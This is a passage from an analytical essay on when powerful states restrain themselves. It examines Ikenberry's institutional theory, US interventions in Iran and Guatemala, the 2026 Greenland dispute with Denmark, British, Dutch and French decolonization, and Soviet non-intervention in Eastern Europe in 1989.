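Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of why victors hold back but doubts that institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. The strongest member may obey the rules because it wrote most of them and they suit it, and the other members are too weak to stop it from breaking them. Roberts similarly complains that Ikenberry does not explain why institutions restrain power in some cases and not in others.

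Ikenberry concedes part of this, writing that the United States tried to lock other countries in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". He also points out that NATO outlasted the Soviet Union, even though countering the Soviets had been its main purpose. NATO's survival fits his theory, but it could also mean that the United States was by then so strong that no ally saw any point in opposing it.

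Ikenberry's best answer to Schweller comes at the end of *After Victory*, in a passage that Roland quotes. He writes that Americans who resent the limits should remember that these have made American power "as durable and acceptable as it is today". On this argument, a dominant state can break the rules but will lose influence if it does. That is more plausible than the claim that institutions can hold a dominant state against its will, but it gives allies less protection, since a leader may not believe the warning or may not care.

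### Iran and Guatemala

The United States treated some countries outside the Western alliance very differently. In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister of Iran, who had nationalized its British-owned oil industry two years earlier. Truman had declined to support a coup, but Eisenhower agreed to one, mainly because he feared that Iran's economic crisis would bring the communists to power. The shah, Iran's monarch, then ruled with American support, and American companies received 40 percent of the consortium that took over the oil.

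In June 1954 the CIA brought down Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala. He had taken unused land from the United Fruit Company, an American banana firm, to give to peasants, and he had communists among his advisers. The CIA armed a few hundred exiles and supplied aircraft to bomb the capital and frighten its residents. The Guatemalan army would not fight for Árbenz, and he resigned. His government had appealed to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States pressed Britain and France into abstaining and kept the matter off the agenda.

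The United States intervened in Guatemala even though it had ratified the charter of the Organization of American States, which forbids a country to intervene "directly or indirectly" in another's affairs. Guatemala had almost no leverage, because the Americans did not need its army or its market and no other power was willing to protect it. The operation was also secret, so Guatemalan diplomats had no debate to follow and no vote to lobby against. This suggests an answer to Roberts. Rules seem to restrain a dominant state when it needs something from the weaker one and cannot act in secret.

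Force was still conceivable inside the alliance. Before the Italian election of 1948, Kennan suggested that it might be better for Italy to ban its Communist Party, even though he expected this to start a civil war, which he noted would give the United States grounds to reoccupy Italian airfields. The communists lost the election, so we don't know what the United States would have done if they had won. Italy joined NATO the following year.

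### The pressure on Denmark over Greenland

Greenland, an Arctic island with about 56,000 people, governs most of its own affairs but belongs to Denmark, a founding member of NATO. In January 2025, shortly before his second term began, Donald Trump said he would not rule out military force to take control of it. KSEV Radio's *A timeline of US President Donald Trump’s interest in Greenland* (2026) traces the dispute, which became a crisis in January 2026, after the United States removed the president of Venezuela by force. The White House said that using the military was "always an option", and Trump said he had to own the island, not merely use a treaty right to put bases there. Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, warned that an American attack would end NATO.

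Several European countries sent small numbers of troops to Greenland. Danish media later reported that Denmark's own forces had brought explosives and blood supplies in case they had to fight. On 17 January Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on eight NATO members: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain (DW, 2026). *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that he also suggested the United States might leave the alliance.

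On 21 January, in a speech at Davos, Trump ruled out force. A few hours later he dropped the tariffs, saying he had agreed the outline of a deal with NATO's secretary-general. The Associated Press reported other pressures: American share prices had just had their worst fall since October, and some American officials worried that the quarrel was turning Europeans against the Board of Peace, which Trump was setting up to oversee the ceasefire in Gaza and wanted them to join. Also on 21 January, the European Parliament's negotiators suspended work on a trade deal with the United States. Brookings' *What follows President Trump’s decision to step back* (2026) gives most of the credit to the markets and the fear of European retaliation. The timing supports this, but too much happened within two days for anyone to say what decided it.

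Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told the Associated Press that Trump's threat to seize Greenland looked like a bluff all along. If he is right, Trump never meant to take the island, and backing down was not restraint. No public evidence shows that Trump had ordered an attack. But he had indicated that he might accept the breakup of NATO to get Greenland, and in July he again said that the United States should control it.

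In 1916 the American secretary of state pressed Denmark to sell the Danish West Indies by threatening to occupy them. Denmark sold them for $25 million, and in return the United States promised not to object to Danish control of all of Greenland. In 1946 Truman's government secretly offered $100 million for Greenland. Denmark refused, and this time the United States did not threaten to take the territory, although it kept its wartime bases there against Danish wishes. NATO did not yet exist, so the alliance cannot explain why Truman accepted the refusal. A 1951 treaty then gave the United States such wide military rights in Greenland that owning the island would have added little to American security.

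The outcome in 2026 was an enlarged version of that treaty, which Trump signed with the Danish and Greenlandic leaders on 22 September. In the text, the three governments reaffirm Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base, open two more sites and propose others. According to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026), the deal has no end date and would also bind an independent Greenland. The threats therefore won the United States something, though much less than the ownership Trump had demanded.

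The parties already describe the deal differently. Trump said it gave the United States "permanent control over security", according to CBS News' *Trump says he's struck deal to give U.S. "permanent control over security"* (2026). The text requires the parties to agree on the details of any further base. If officials cannot agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The clause sets no further step if the ministers also disagree.

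Events so far fit Ikenberry's modest claim better than the idea that an alliance can bind its strongest member. The treaty did not prevent the threats, and no ally could have defended Greenland against a determined American attack. Yet because the two sides depended on each other for trade and diplomatic support, the threats quickly began to hurt the United States. They also did some of the damage Ikenberry predicts. Brookings describes Europe as increasingly trying to protect itself from American unpredictability, and Canada's prime minister proposed that smaller countries band together against aggressive great powers.

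Greenland's parliament approved the agreement in November without opposition. Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, leaving only a diplomatic note to Washington before it could take effect (ABC News, *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US*, 2026). Trump has not clearly given up his claim to Greenland. When reporters at the signing asked whether he had ruled out acquiring it, he did not answer (Amiri and Keaten, *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions*, 2026).

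## Decolonization in India, Indonesia and Algeria

Several European allies that benefited from American restraint ruled much weaker peoples overseas at the time. Britain left India in 1947. The Netherlands gave up Indonesia in 1949 after two military offensives, and France gave up Algeria in 1962 after more than seven years of war. All three were democracies, and each had crushed at least one revolt in the colony it left.

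None of these exits went as European officials had hoped. According to Jansen and Osterhammel's *Decolonization* (2017), the original plan was to hand over power across several decades to trusted local leaders who would stay on friendly terms. Instead, governments that had expected to stay for a generation left within a few years, for reasons that differed a good deal.

### Britain in India, 1942 and 1947

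In August 1942, with Japanese forces just across the border in Burma, the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, demanded that Britain leave at once and called for mass civil disobedience. The next morning the police arrested Mohandas Gandhi and most of the party's other leaders. Crowds responded by cutting telegraph wires, tearing up railway lines and burning police stations. The viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Churchill that this was by far the most serious rebellion since 1857. He used 57 battalions to put it down, and the worst was over in about two months. He also let aircraft machine-gun people sabotaging the railways. The government counted about a thousand dead, while nationalist estimates run up to ten thousand.

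Britain could therefore still hold India by force in 1942, with an Indian army that stayed loyal. Clement Attlee, the Labour prime minister who let India go five years later, was then Churchill's deputy and chaired the cabinet meeting that approved the arrests. He had long favoured Indian self-government, and earlier in 1942 the cabinet had offered it for after the war, so a change of heart is a poor explanation for the different outcome in 1947. By then the war had ended, and Britain could no longer ask as much of its soldiers.

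Lord Wavell, who became viceroy in 1943, kept warning London how weak British rule had become. The elite civil service that ran the country had fewer than a thousand officers, about half of them Indian, and Britain had stopped recruiting for it during the war. British conscripts wanted to go home, and in January 1946 thousands of British airmen in India and elsewhere went on strike over slow demobilization. The army had tried three officers who had joined a Japanese-backed force of Indian prisoners of war, and much of the public treated the three as heroes. Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief, cancelled their sentences of transportation for life because he feared enforcing them would break up the army.

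On 18 February 1946 Indian sailors in Bombay mutinied over bad food and racial abuse. Within days the mutiny spread to 78 ships and some 20,000 men. More than 200 people died in riots in the city before the sailors surrendered on the advice of nationalist politicians. The British cabinet had already decided in January to send three ministers to negotiate independence, and it announced their mission the day after the mutiny began, although some accounts credit the mutiny with the British decision to leave. The mutiny did make it harder to argue that Indian forces would put down another revolt like that of 1942.

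In September 1946 Wavell told the government that Britain could not keep governing the whole of India for more than about eighteen months. He proposed a withdrawal in stages, to finish by the spring of 1948. Ministers disliked a plan that looked like a military retreat, but they had no better information than he did. In a private note late that year, Attlee listed the reasons Britain could not hold India by force. It had too few troops to defeat a widespread guerrilla movement. Indian soldiers might not stay loyal, and British soldiers might refuse to act. Voters, especially Labour's own, would not accept the use of force, and Britain would be in an impossible position at the United Nations.

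Attlee's note is good evidence that inability and cost weighed heavily. He did not argue anywhere in his list that holding India would be wrong. But some of his colleagues, including Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted to stay longer, and Attlee, like Diodotus, had reason to use only arguments that would persuade them.

Britain also owed India about £1.3 billion by the end of the war, because it had bought supplies and paid for Indian troops overseas largely on credit. This removed one reason for staying, because before the war India had been the debtor and British rule had helped to guarantee repayment. Britain's handling of the debt is also a small case of restraint in the strict sense. Churchill had wanted to deduct the cost of defending India, and Britain controlled the account, so it could have cancelled much of what it owed. The Attlee government froze most of the money and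 released it over the following years. Self-interest may explain this too, as other countries also held large sums in London and would have noticed a default.

### The haste of partition

In February 1947 Attlee announced that Britain would leave by June 1948. He replaced Wavell with Lord Mountbatten, who brought the date forward to 15 August 1947. The Indian National Congress and the Muslim League could not agree on a common government, so Britain divided the country into India and Pakistan. Cyril Radcliffe, a British lawyer who had never been to India, had about five weeks to draw the borders. Mountbatten held back the result until two days after independence. His staff had noted that the earlier Britain published it, the more responsibility Britain would bear for the disorder that followed.

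Some 12 to 15 million people fled across the new borders. Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000, a British figure from the time, to 2 million, and many historians put the number between half a million and a million. In the Punjab, where the killing was worst, the force responsible for keeping the peace had perhaps 25,000 men for an area with more than 14 million people. British troops still in the country had orders to stay out of the fighting unless British lives were in danger.

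Mountbatten argued that a slower exit would have been worse. Riots in Calcutta had killed at least 4,000 people in August 1946, and the administration was losing control. He may have been right, but a few more months would have allowed time to publish the borders and move troops before the handover.

Britain's withdrawal from India was restraint only in a weak sense, because Britain had little left to gain there and doubted that it could keep control. Leaving in a hurry was not restraint at all, since it saved Britain trouble and expense but harmed Indians and Pakistanis.

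### The two Dutch offensives in Indonesia

Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta, the leading Indonesian nationalists, declared independence on 17 August 1945, two days after Japan surrendered. Most Dutch politicians regarded their Republic as a Japanese invention. *Beyond the Pale* (Oostindie, 2022) traces how slowly this view changed. In 1935 the Dutch governor-general had said that the colony might be ready for some form of independence in another three hundred years. By 1945 officials were thinking in decades, and by 1946 in years. In early October 1945 Hubertus van Mook, the top Dutch official in Indonesia, promised to have Sukarno caught "in a cage", but two weeks later he wanted to negotiate with him.

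British troops, who had arrived first to disarm the Japanese, did much to bring about these talks by refusing for months to let new Dutch troops land. They lifted the ban only when the Dutch agreed to negotiate in March 1946. That November the two sides signed the Linggarjati Agreement, in which the Netherlands accepted that the Republic existed and promised early independence to a federal Indonesia linked to the Dutch crown. Neither side carried it out. Most Dutch politicians thought the Netherlands had conceded too much, and the Indonesian army's commanders thought the Republic had.

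The Dutch believed they could not afford to leave Indonesia. A 1945 estimate put the colony's contribution to prewar national income at almost 14 percent, and in April 1947 Prime Minister Louis Beel warned that the Netherlands would go bankrupt without it. The Dutch army attacked on 21 July and in two weeks seized much of the Republic's most productive land, including plantations. The government called this a "police action" because it regarded the fighting as an internal matter. The expected profits did not follow, and foreign sympathy for the Republic grew.

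The second offensive lasted from 19 December 1948 to 5 January 1949. Dutch troops took the Republic's capital, Yogyakarta, and captured Sukarno, Hatta and most of the cabinet. But Indonesian guerrillas fought on across Java, and the Dutch had too few troops to suppress them. TracesOfWar, a website about battlefields and memorials, puts the death toll for the whole conflict at about 5,000 Dutch soldiers and 100,000 Indonesians. *Article on the number of Indonesian casualties of war, 1945-1949*, from KITLV, a Dutch institute for Southeast Asian studies, calls all the figures for Indonesians very rough guesses. The research programme behind *Beyond the Pale* concluded that extreme Dutch violence was structural, meaning that commanders and politicians tolerated it or did not care.

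Dutch democracy did little to prevent any of this. Opinion polls showed steady support for a tough policy. Of the two main parties in government, the Catholic party favoured a hard line throughout, and the Labour party had doubts but kept voting for force. In 1946 parliament quickly amended the constitution so the government could send conscripts. Thousands refused to go, but only a few percent of them gave political reasons.

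### The American threat to Dutch aid

On 22 December 1948, three days into the second Dutch offensive, the United States halted Marshall aid to the Dutch colony but not to the Netherlands itself, which depended on it. The Otago Daily Times' *Marshall Aid Halted* (1948) reported that the colony had already been allocated $61,790,958. The whole programme for Indonesia was only about $64 million, and deliveries of approved goods continued, so the measure was largely symbolic. A cable from the Australian embassy in Washington to its Department of External Affairs (1948) shows that American officials had stopped approving spending for the colony before the attack. They had approved none in December, after averaging more than $5 million a week.

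Washington's reasons were mostly strategic. An American assessment of 10 January 1949, reproduced in *Consequences of Dutch Police* (2024), listed the ways the offensive had damaged American security: it had weakened the United Nations, given the Soviet Union propaganda, and possibly started an Asian bloc hostile to the United States. The Republic had also crushed a communist revolt in September 1948, so American officials no longer had to choose between opposing colonialism and opposing communism. On 28 January the UN Security Council, in its *Resolution on the Indonesian Question* (1949), found continued Dutch occupation of the Republic's territory incompatible with a lasting settlement and called for the release of the captured leaders and a transfer of sovereignty by July 1950.

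American officials were cautious about using their leverage over the Netherlands, an ally they wanted in NATO. In a telegram of 9 March, Acheson (1949), the Secretary of State, denied that Washington was using military aid as a "big stick" and asked diplomats not to use it as direct leverage. He was much blunter on 31 March, when he met Dirk Stikker, the Dutch foreign minister. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949), Acheson told Stikker that many Americans thought the Dutch guilty of aggression, that economic aid was in serious danger, and that there was "no chance whatever" of Congress paying for Dutch military supplies without a settlement. Stikker answered that his government might reconsider signing the North Atlantic Treaty, but it signed four days later.

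In 1949 Acheson could present his warning as a forecast of what Congress would do. He said the administration opposed a Senate amendment that would have cut off Dutch aid, but he could not guarantee its defeat. His inability to control Congress made the warning easier to believe, although Congress had made Baruch's promises harder to believe in 1946.

Historians disagree about how much the warning achieved. *Showdown in the East Indies*, from the Roosevelt Institute for American Studies, gives American pressure a leading part. The economic historian Pierre van der Eng objects in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49* (1988) that neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat to stop it in December 1948 prevented an offensive. According to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of his article, thinking inside the Dutch government changed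 early in 1949. Hans Hirschfeld, an influential official, argued that if Indonesia guaranteed property rights and the transfer of profits, the Netherlands could protect its investments better through a settlement than by ruling the country.

Both accounts fit the dates. The threat did not stop the army in December, but Acheson's warning came five weeks before Dutch and Indonesian negotiators reached a preliminary agreement on 7 May. Hirschfeld's argument let ministers accept an outcome that the guerrillas, the Security Council and the Americans were already making hard to avoid. The Netherlands transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949. Indonesia took over substantial colonial debts, and Dutch firms kept sending profits home until Indonesia seized the firms in 1957. The Dutch also kept western New Guinea until 1962–63, when they gave it up, again under American pressure. The Dutch withdrawal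 was hardly restraint, since the Netherlands had already tried force twice.

### Why France fought for Algeria

Most of Algeria was legally part of France. The French began to conquer it in 1830 and later turned its north into three departments, the units that make up mainland France, with deputies in the Paris parliament. About a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims. From 1947 each group elected half of a local assembly, although the Muslim electorate was far larger, and officials rigged the elections for the Muslim half. After Muslim rioters killed about a hundred Europeans around Sétif in May 1945, French forces and settler militias killed thousands of Muslims.

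The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France had negotiated the French exit from Indochina and promised self-government to Tunisia that summer, but he told parliament that the Algerian departments were part of the Republic. His interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that Algeria was France. Tunisia and Morocco, which were legally protectorates and had fewer settlers, became independent in March 1956. France agreed to this partly to concentrate its forces on Algeria.

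France had roughly 50,000 soldiers in Algeria when the revolt started. By the end of 1956 it had some 400,000, many of them conscripts. It needed that many to guard farms, roads and towns across a large country and to close the borders with Tunisia and Morocco. The army also tortured suspects on a large scale and moved about two million villagers into camps. The discovery of oil in the Sahara in 1956 gave France another reason to stay. Many officers had fought in Indochina and were determined not to lose again.

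No French government in these years was strong enough to leave Algeria. Guy Mollet, a socialist, became prime minister in early 1956 after promising peace. When he visited Algiers that February, settlers pelted him with tomatoes, and he dropped the liberal general he had chosen to govern Algeria. A month later parliament gave him emergency powers, and he sent conscripts to fight there. In April 1958 parliament brought down a later government for seeming ready to accept American and British mediation. Outside pressure strengthened the French hard-liners, though it had helped push the Dutch to leave Indonesia.

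The army's veto was the most dangerous. On 13 May 1958, when parliament was about to approve a prime minister whom the settlers distrusted, a crowd seized the government building in Algiers, and generals joined the revolt. Paratroopers took Corsica and planned a landing near Paris. Parliament gave power to Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader, whom the rebels expected to keep Algeria French.

### De Gaulle's exit and the fate of the harkis

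De Gaulle took almost four more years to end the war. He first had voters approve a new constitution that made the president much stronger, and he gradually moved unreliable officers out of Algeria. A large offensive in 1959 broke up most of the FLN's bigger units. That September, with the army in its strongest position of the war, he offered Algerians a choice between independence, full integration with France and something in between. In a January 1961 referendum, 75 percent of voters backed self-determination.

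Four generals seized Algiers on 22 April 1961 to stop de Gaulle from ending the war. He appeared on television in uniform and forbade every soldier to obey them. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, many refused their officers' orders, and the putsch collapsed within days. Conscription had made a larger war possible in 1956, but by 1961 it had filled the army with young men who would not fight their own government to prolong the war.

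De Gaulle's motives seem to have had little to do with Algerian rights. He said publicly in April 1961 that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and he wanted the money and men for a modern army with nuclear weapons. According to the later memoirs of Alain Peyrefitte, a politician close to him, he also rejected integration because he did not want millions of Muslims to become full French citizens. He did try to keep the most valuable part, the Sahara with its oil. He insisted for years that it was separate from Algeria and conceded the point only in September 1961. He also had Peyrefitte float a plan to partition the country, partly as a threat.

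France and the FLN signed the Evian Accords on 18 March 1962. The FLN got independence for all of Algeria. France kept its share of the oil, a naval base for fifteen years and its nuclear test sites for five. Settlers had three years to choose a nationality, and both sides promised not to punish anyone for what they had done in the war. Voters in mainland France approved the accords by more than 90 percent in April, and Algerians chose independence almost unanimously in July. Most historians put Algerian deaths in the war between 250,000 and 400,000, while the Algerian government's figure is 1.5 million.

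Algeria is a stronger example of restraint than India or Indonesia in one respect, which is that France could have held it for years longer. But France gave Algeria up only after fighting a war to keep it, and largely because it no longer thought the country was worth what it took to keep it.

The promise of no reprisals did little to protect the harkis, Algerian Muslims who had served France as auxiliary soldiers. Once French forces stood down, nothing forced the FLN to keep it. French ministers ordered officers not to bring harkis to France outside a small official scheme, and threatened to punish those who did. French troops in Algeria, still numerous that summer, mostly stayed in barracks while mobs and FLN fighters killed former auxiliaries and sometimes their families. Estimates of the number killed range from about 10,000 to 150,000. Tens of thousands of people reached France anyway,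 and the government put many of them in camps. President Emmanuel Macron asked the harkis for forgiveness in 2021.

Most of the Europeans fled as well, about 650,000 or more in 1962 alone. As in the Punjab, the departing power had the means to protect people but chose not to take on the burden.

### Democracy and colonial war

Democracy may make a peaceful exit from empire more likely, but it does not guarantee one. Britain, the Netherlands and France were all democracies, and two of them fought long colonial wars. In *Letting go without a fight*, Goldsmith and He (2008) used data on imperial states and their colonies from 1900 to 1994 to test statistically whether each side's type of government and their relative power were related to war between them as the colony moved towards independence. They also checked which results held under different assumptions and used simulations to estimate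 the size of the effect before and after independence.

Democratic empires were significantly less likely to fight such wars, while the colony's own political system made no significant difference. This differs from the better-known "democratic peace", in which democracies rarely fight each other but often fight other states. The restraint of democratic empires came mainly from institutional limits on leaders, and much less from mass politics or party competition.

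Goldsmith and He also found that war was more likely when the colony was closer in power to its ruler, and less likely when the empire was in decline. The second result fits poorly with the "better now than later" logic of preventive war. Britain's withdrawal from India in 1947 suggests why colonies might be different. A declining empire has less to spend on holding territory, and a former colony is rarely a threat to it.

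The study covers only wars between ruler and colony, so it leaves out much of what happened in India. Britain had a democratic government when it quickly suppressed the 1942 revolt, and the partition killings were not a war against Britain. A low rate of colonial war is therefore weak evidence of how well an empire treated the people it was leaving.

### Veto power and moral argument

Checks on leaders look much less benign in the French case. According to The Portobello Bookshop's summary of *Ending Empire* (2005), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argues that the more a government divides power, the more chances hard-liners have to block concessions and the more likely violence becomes. He compares the British, French and Dutch empires with authoritarian Portugal and the Soviet Union.

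| | India, 1947 | Indonesia, 1949 | Algeria, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European residents | Few permanent settlers | A few hundred thousand before the war, mostly of mixed descent | About a million |
| Legal position | Part of the British Empire | Overseas part of the Dutch kingdom | Mostly departments of France |
| Who could block an exit | Nobody, once Labour had a large majority | The Catholics and other coalition partners | Settlers, the army and small parties in parliament |
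| Outside pressure | Limited | Strong, through aid and the Security Council | Limited, and unpopular in France |

France also offers a comparison over time. Six prime ministers failed to end the war under a constitution that let any shift in parliament bring them down. De Gaulle ended it under a new constitution that made governments harder to topple. Spruyt's theory predicts this, but by 1962 the French were also tired of the war, and de Gaulle had a prestige that Mollet would have lacked under any constitution.

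Goldsmith and He's finding need not contradict Spruyt's. Limits on a leader's power make any large change harder. Before a war, a leader may struggle to get approval and money to fight. Once a war is under way, or once the law treats a colony as part of the nation, the same limits can prevent the leader from withdrawing. In Algeria, they protected French rule.

In *Decolonization in Britain and France* (1984), Miles Kahler examines the internal politics of parties in both countries. He argues that by the 1950s the colonies no longer mattered much to either economy, so the choice to leave or stay was political. British Conservatives who wanted to keep the empire were divided, had no other party to join and faced leaders with firm control. British voters also cared less than French ones about national status. The French government could not rely on its own colonial administrators to carry out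 its policy. Kahler adds that violence in a colony hardened opinion at home, which made a gradual exit harder. His account fits the 1950s better than it fits the Dutch in 1947, who attacked because they thought Indonesia was worth a great deal.

Spruyt and Kahler explain why some exits were bloodier than others, but they say less about why every large European empire ended within about thirty years of 1945. Crawford (2002) addresses that question in *Argument and Change in World Politics*. According to the summary in Rider University's catalogue, she argues that ethical arguments, rather than power politics or economics, explain decolonization. She treats political decisions as chains of practical reasoning, in which someone proposes a goal, claims that a certain action will achieve it, and concludes that the government should act. Opponents can attack the goal, the causal claim, the conclusion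 or the feasibility of the action. She points out that even governments that use force have to give reasons, because coercing people for long periods is expensive. Her history runs from the campaigns against slavery and forced labour, through the League of Nations' idea of colonies as a "sacred trust", to self-determination.

The private record of the three exits gives Crawford's argument limited support. Attlee argued in his note that Britain could not feasibly hold India, Hirschfeld disputed the belief that Dutch profits required Dutch rule, and de Gaulle thought the goal was not worth its cost. None of them rested his case on the right of Indians, Indonesians or Algerians to govern themselves. The best evidence for Crawford comes from outsiders. Acheson told Stikker that a deep-rooted conviction among Americans that "the Dutch were wrong" had put the aid at risk. He may have exaggerated,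 but a moral judgement in one country could in this way impose a material cost on another, even though most Dutch voters did not share that judgement.

Portugal is the hardest case for her theory. It heard the same arguments at the United Nations as everyone else, yet its dictatorship fought in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique for more than a decade. The French generals had rebelled in 1961 to keep Algeria, but the Portuguese officers who overthrew their government in April 1974 had tired of the colonial wars. Within about nineteen months all three colonies were independent.

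## The Soviet decision not to use force in Eastern Europe, 1989

In 1989 the Soviet Union, a one-party state, let communist rule collapse across Eastern Europe and sent no troops to save it. Portugal's dictatorship, by contrast, had fought to keep its colonies. The Soviet decision is the clearest case of restraint by a government that could not be voted out.

### Whether Moscow could have intervened

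The Soviet Union had plundered eastern Germany after 1945, and it had repeatedly used its army to keep communists in power in Eastern Europe. In November 1956 it crushed a revolution in Hungary, and about 2,500 Hungarians died. In August 1968 several hundred thousand Soviet and allied troops occupied Czechoslovakia to end reforms by the country's own communist leaders. Soviet officials justified the second invasion by saying that communist countries had a duty to defend communist rule in any of them. Western writers called this the Brezhnev Doctrine, after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

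In the autumn of 1989 the Soviet Union still had 380,000 troops in East Germany alone. The historian Kramer judges in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, based on Soviet and East European archives, that the army could have kept the communist governments in power if Soviet leaders had been willing to shed blood. They also had an easier option than invasion, because the East German leaders were ready to use their own police and soldiers against protesters and mainly needed Moscow's consent.

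### Poland, 1980 and 1981

Soviet leaders were already reluctant to invade Eastern European countries before Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In 1980 Polish workers founded Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had millions of members and threatened communist rule. That December Soviet forces prepared to enter Poland, but Leonid Brezhnev held them back after the Polish leader warned him that Poles would resist.

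A year later, on 10 December 1981, the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, discussed whether to send troops if the Polish government could not suppress Solidarity by itself, according to the working notes in Wilson Center's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo*. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had been ambassador to Hungary during the Soviet invasion of 1956. He said, "We can't risk such a step." Even if Solidarity took control of Poland, he added, "that's the way it will be". He feared Western sanctions and said that the Soviet Union had to look after itself first. Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, thought an invasion would be a catastrophe and ruin years of Soviet peace diplomacy.

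No one at the Politburo meeting argued that invading Poland would be wrong. The members wanted the Polish communists to use force instead, and Moscow had been pressing them to crack down. Three days after the meeting, the Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, declared martial law and had thousands of people arrested, so the Politburo did not have to live with a Solidarity government. But Andropov's willingness to accept one is more credible because he had doubted at the meeting that Jaruzelski would act.

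Gorbachev already belonged to this Politburo. The minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *Poland discussed in Soviet bloc* (2016) list him at a meeting on 29 October 1981, where members worried that Jaruzelski was doing too little. In 1986, by then the Soviet leader, he defended martial law at length in a speech to the Polish party.

### How the policy changed

Gorbachev became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985. He later said that he told the East European leaders that year to stop counting on Soviet troops. Kramer compared this claim with the transcripts and found it untrue. In his first years Gorbachev wanted a tighter alliance, and he had the Warsaw Pact renewed for thirty years, although some members preferred five or ten. In April 1987 he told people in Bratislava that Moscow had drawn the right conclusions in 1968.

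Gorbachev's policy changed in 1988. His first economic reforms had failed, and he decided that the economy could not recover without political reform and lower military spending. He had also removed many opponents from the leadership. In October his adviser Georgii Shakhnazarov warned him that a crisis might engulf the whole communist world at once, and that the Soviet Union must completely rule out responding with military force. Gorbachev feared a violent uprising like Hungary's in 1956. If he did nothing, his rivals would accuse him of betrayal and try to remove him, but if he invaded, he would wreck his reforms and his relations with the West.

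On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,300 tanks from Eastern Europe within two years, whatever NATO did. He gave Erich Honecker, the East German leader, three days' notice. Some Politburo members objected that the Eastern European allies would conclude Moscow no longer meant to rescue them, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the general staff, resigned.

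The Soviet government then reviewed its promises of military help. On 25 March 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and a third official sent Gorbachev a ten-page memorandum. They argued that the Warsaw Pact covered only attacks from outside, and that internal crises "do not require us to take any sorts of measures". According to Kramer, Gorbachev persuaded the Politburo that spring to rule out military action even if the communist governments fell. In the passages Kramer quotes from the memorandum, the three officials denied a duty to intervene but did not rule out intervening. Soviet conduct over the following months is better evidence that the leaders had ruled out military action.

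Soviet leaders kept their decision not to use force secret, even from the East European governments, to avoid demoralizing them. People who joined the protests in 1989 therefore had to risk their lives on a guess about Soviet intentions.

### Poland, Hungary and East Germany in 1989

On 4 June 1989 Poland held partly free elections, and Solidarity won all but one of the 261 seats it was allowed to contest. On the same day the Chinese army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing, perhaps more than a thousand. Hard-line East European leaders admired this "Chinese solution". Gorbachev had visited Beijing less than three weeks before, and his advisers later recalled that news of the killings shook him.

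In August, as Solidarity prepared to form a government in Poland, the Romanian dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, proposed that the Warsaw Pact countries act together to stop it. The Soviet Politburo refused. When the Polish party leader held out for more ministries, Gorbachev spent forty minutes on the telephone advising him to avoid a confrontation. The party gave way, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity became prime minister. Besides staying out, the Soviet leadership had helped an opposition movement into office, though only after obtaining Solidarity's assurance that Poland would remain in the Warsaw Pact.

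The next test came in Hungary, which had begun to dismantle the barriers on its Austrian border that spring. Thousands of East Germans travelled to Hungary hoping to reach West Germany. West Germany promised Hungary financial support, and on 10 September the Hungarian government announced that it would let them leave. When the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, asked Gorbachev about the plan, Gorbachev answered only that "the Hungarians are good people". Within several weeks more than 230,000 East Germans had gone west.

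Mass protests then spread through East Germany. Gorbachev visited in early October and made clear to the party leaders that Honecker should go. Soviet officials told them that Moscow wanted no repression, and Soviet troops received orders to stay in their barracks. Kramer cites the Soviet ambassador's memoirs for these orders, which are weaker evidence than a military document, but the troops did stay in their barracks. Honecker and his security minister still hoped for permission to crack down, but thought it impractical to do so against Soviet wishes. Their colleagues removed Honecker on 17 October. Three weeks later a spokesman misread new travel rules on television, crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, and border guards let them through.

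In December the Romanian army and Ceauşescu's security forces fought each other in Bucharest, and someone fired on the Soviet embassy. The American and French governments said they would welcome Soviet intervention against Ceauşescu's men. The Politburo met to discuss the crisis but did not seriously consider sending troops. Fear of Western sanctions cannot explain this decision, though Soviet leaders had little to gain in Romania and had withdrawn their army from a ten-year war in Afghanistan only that February.

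### What Gorbachev expected his allies to do

Gorbachev expected the communist parties of Eastern Europe to reform as his own was doing, win back some popular support and stay in power. He thought a reformed Warsaw Pact would be stronger than the old one. Later, some Soviet officials hoped that a security system for the whole continent would replace both the pact and NATO. Instead, the communists lost power, the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and its East European members later joined NATO.

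Gorbachev's early restraint is less impressive because he underestimated how much he was giving up. *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) argues that he would have been quite happy to keep the bloc if its citizens had not organized against their governments. But by late August 1989 he could see a non-communist government in Warsaw, and he kept refusing to use force as his losses grew. That refusal is better evidence of conviction than anything he said in 1988, though it is not conclusive, since by then a crackdown would also have lost him more Western goodwill.

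### Economic decline or new beliefs

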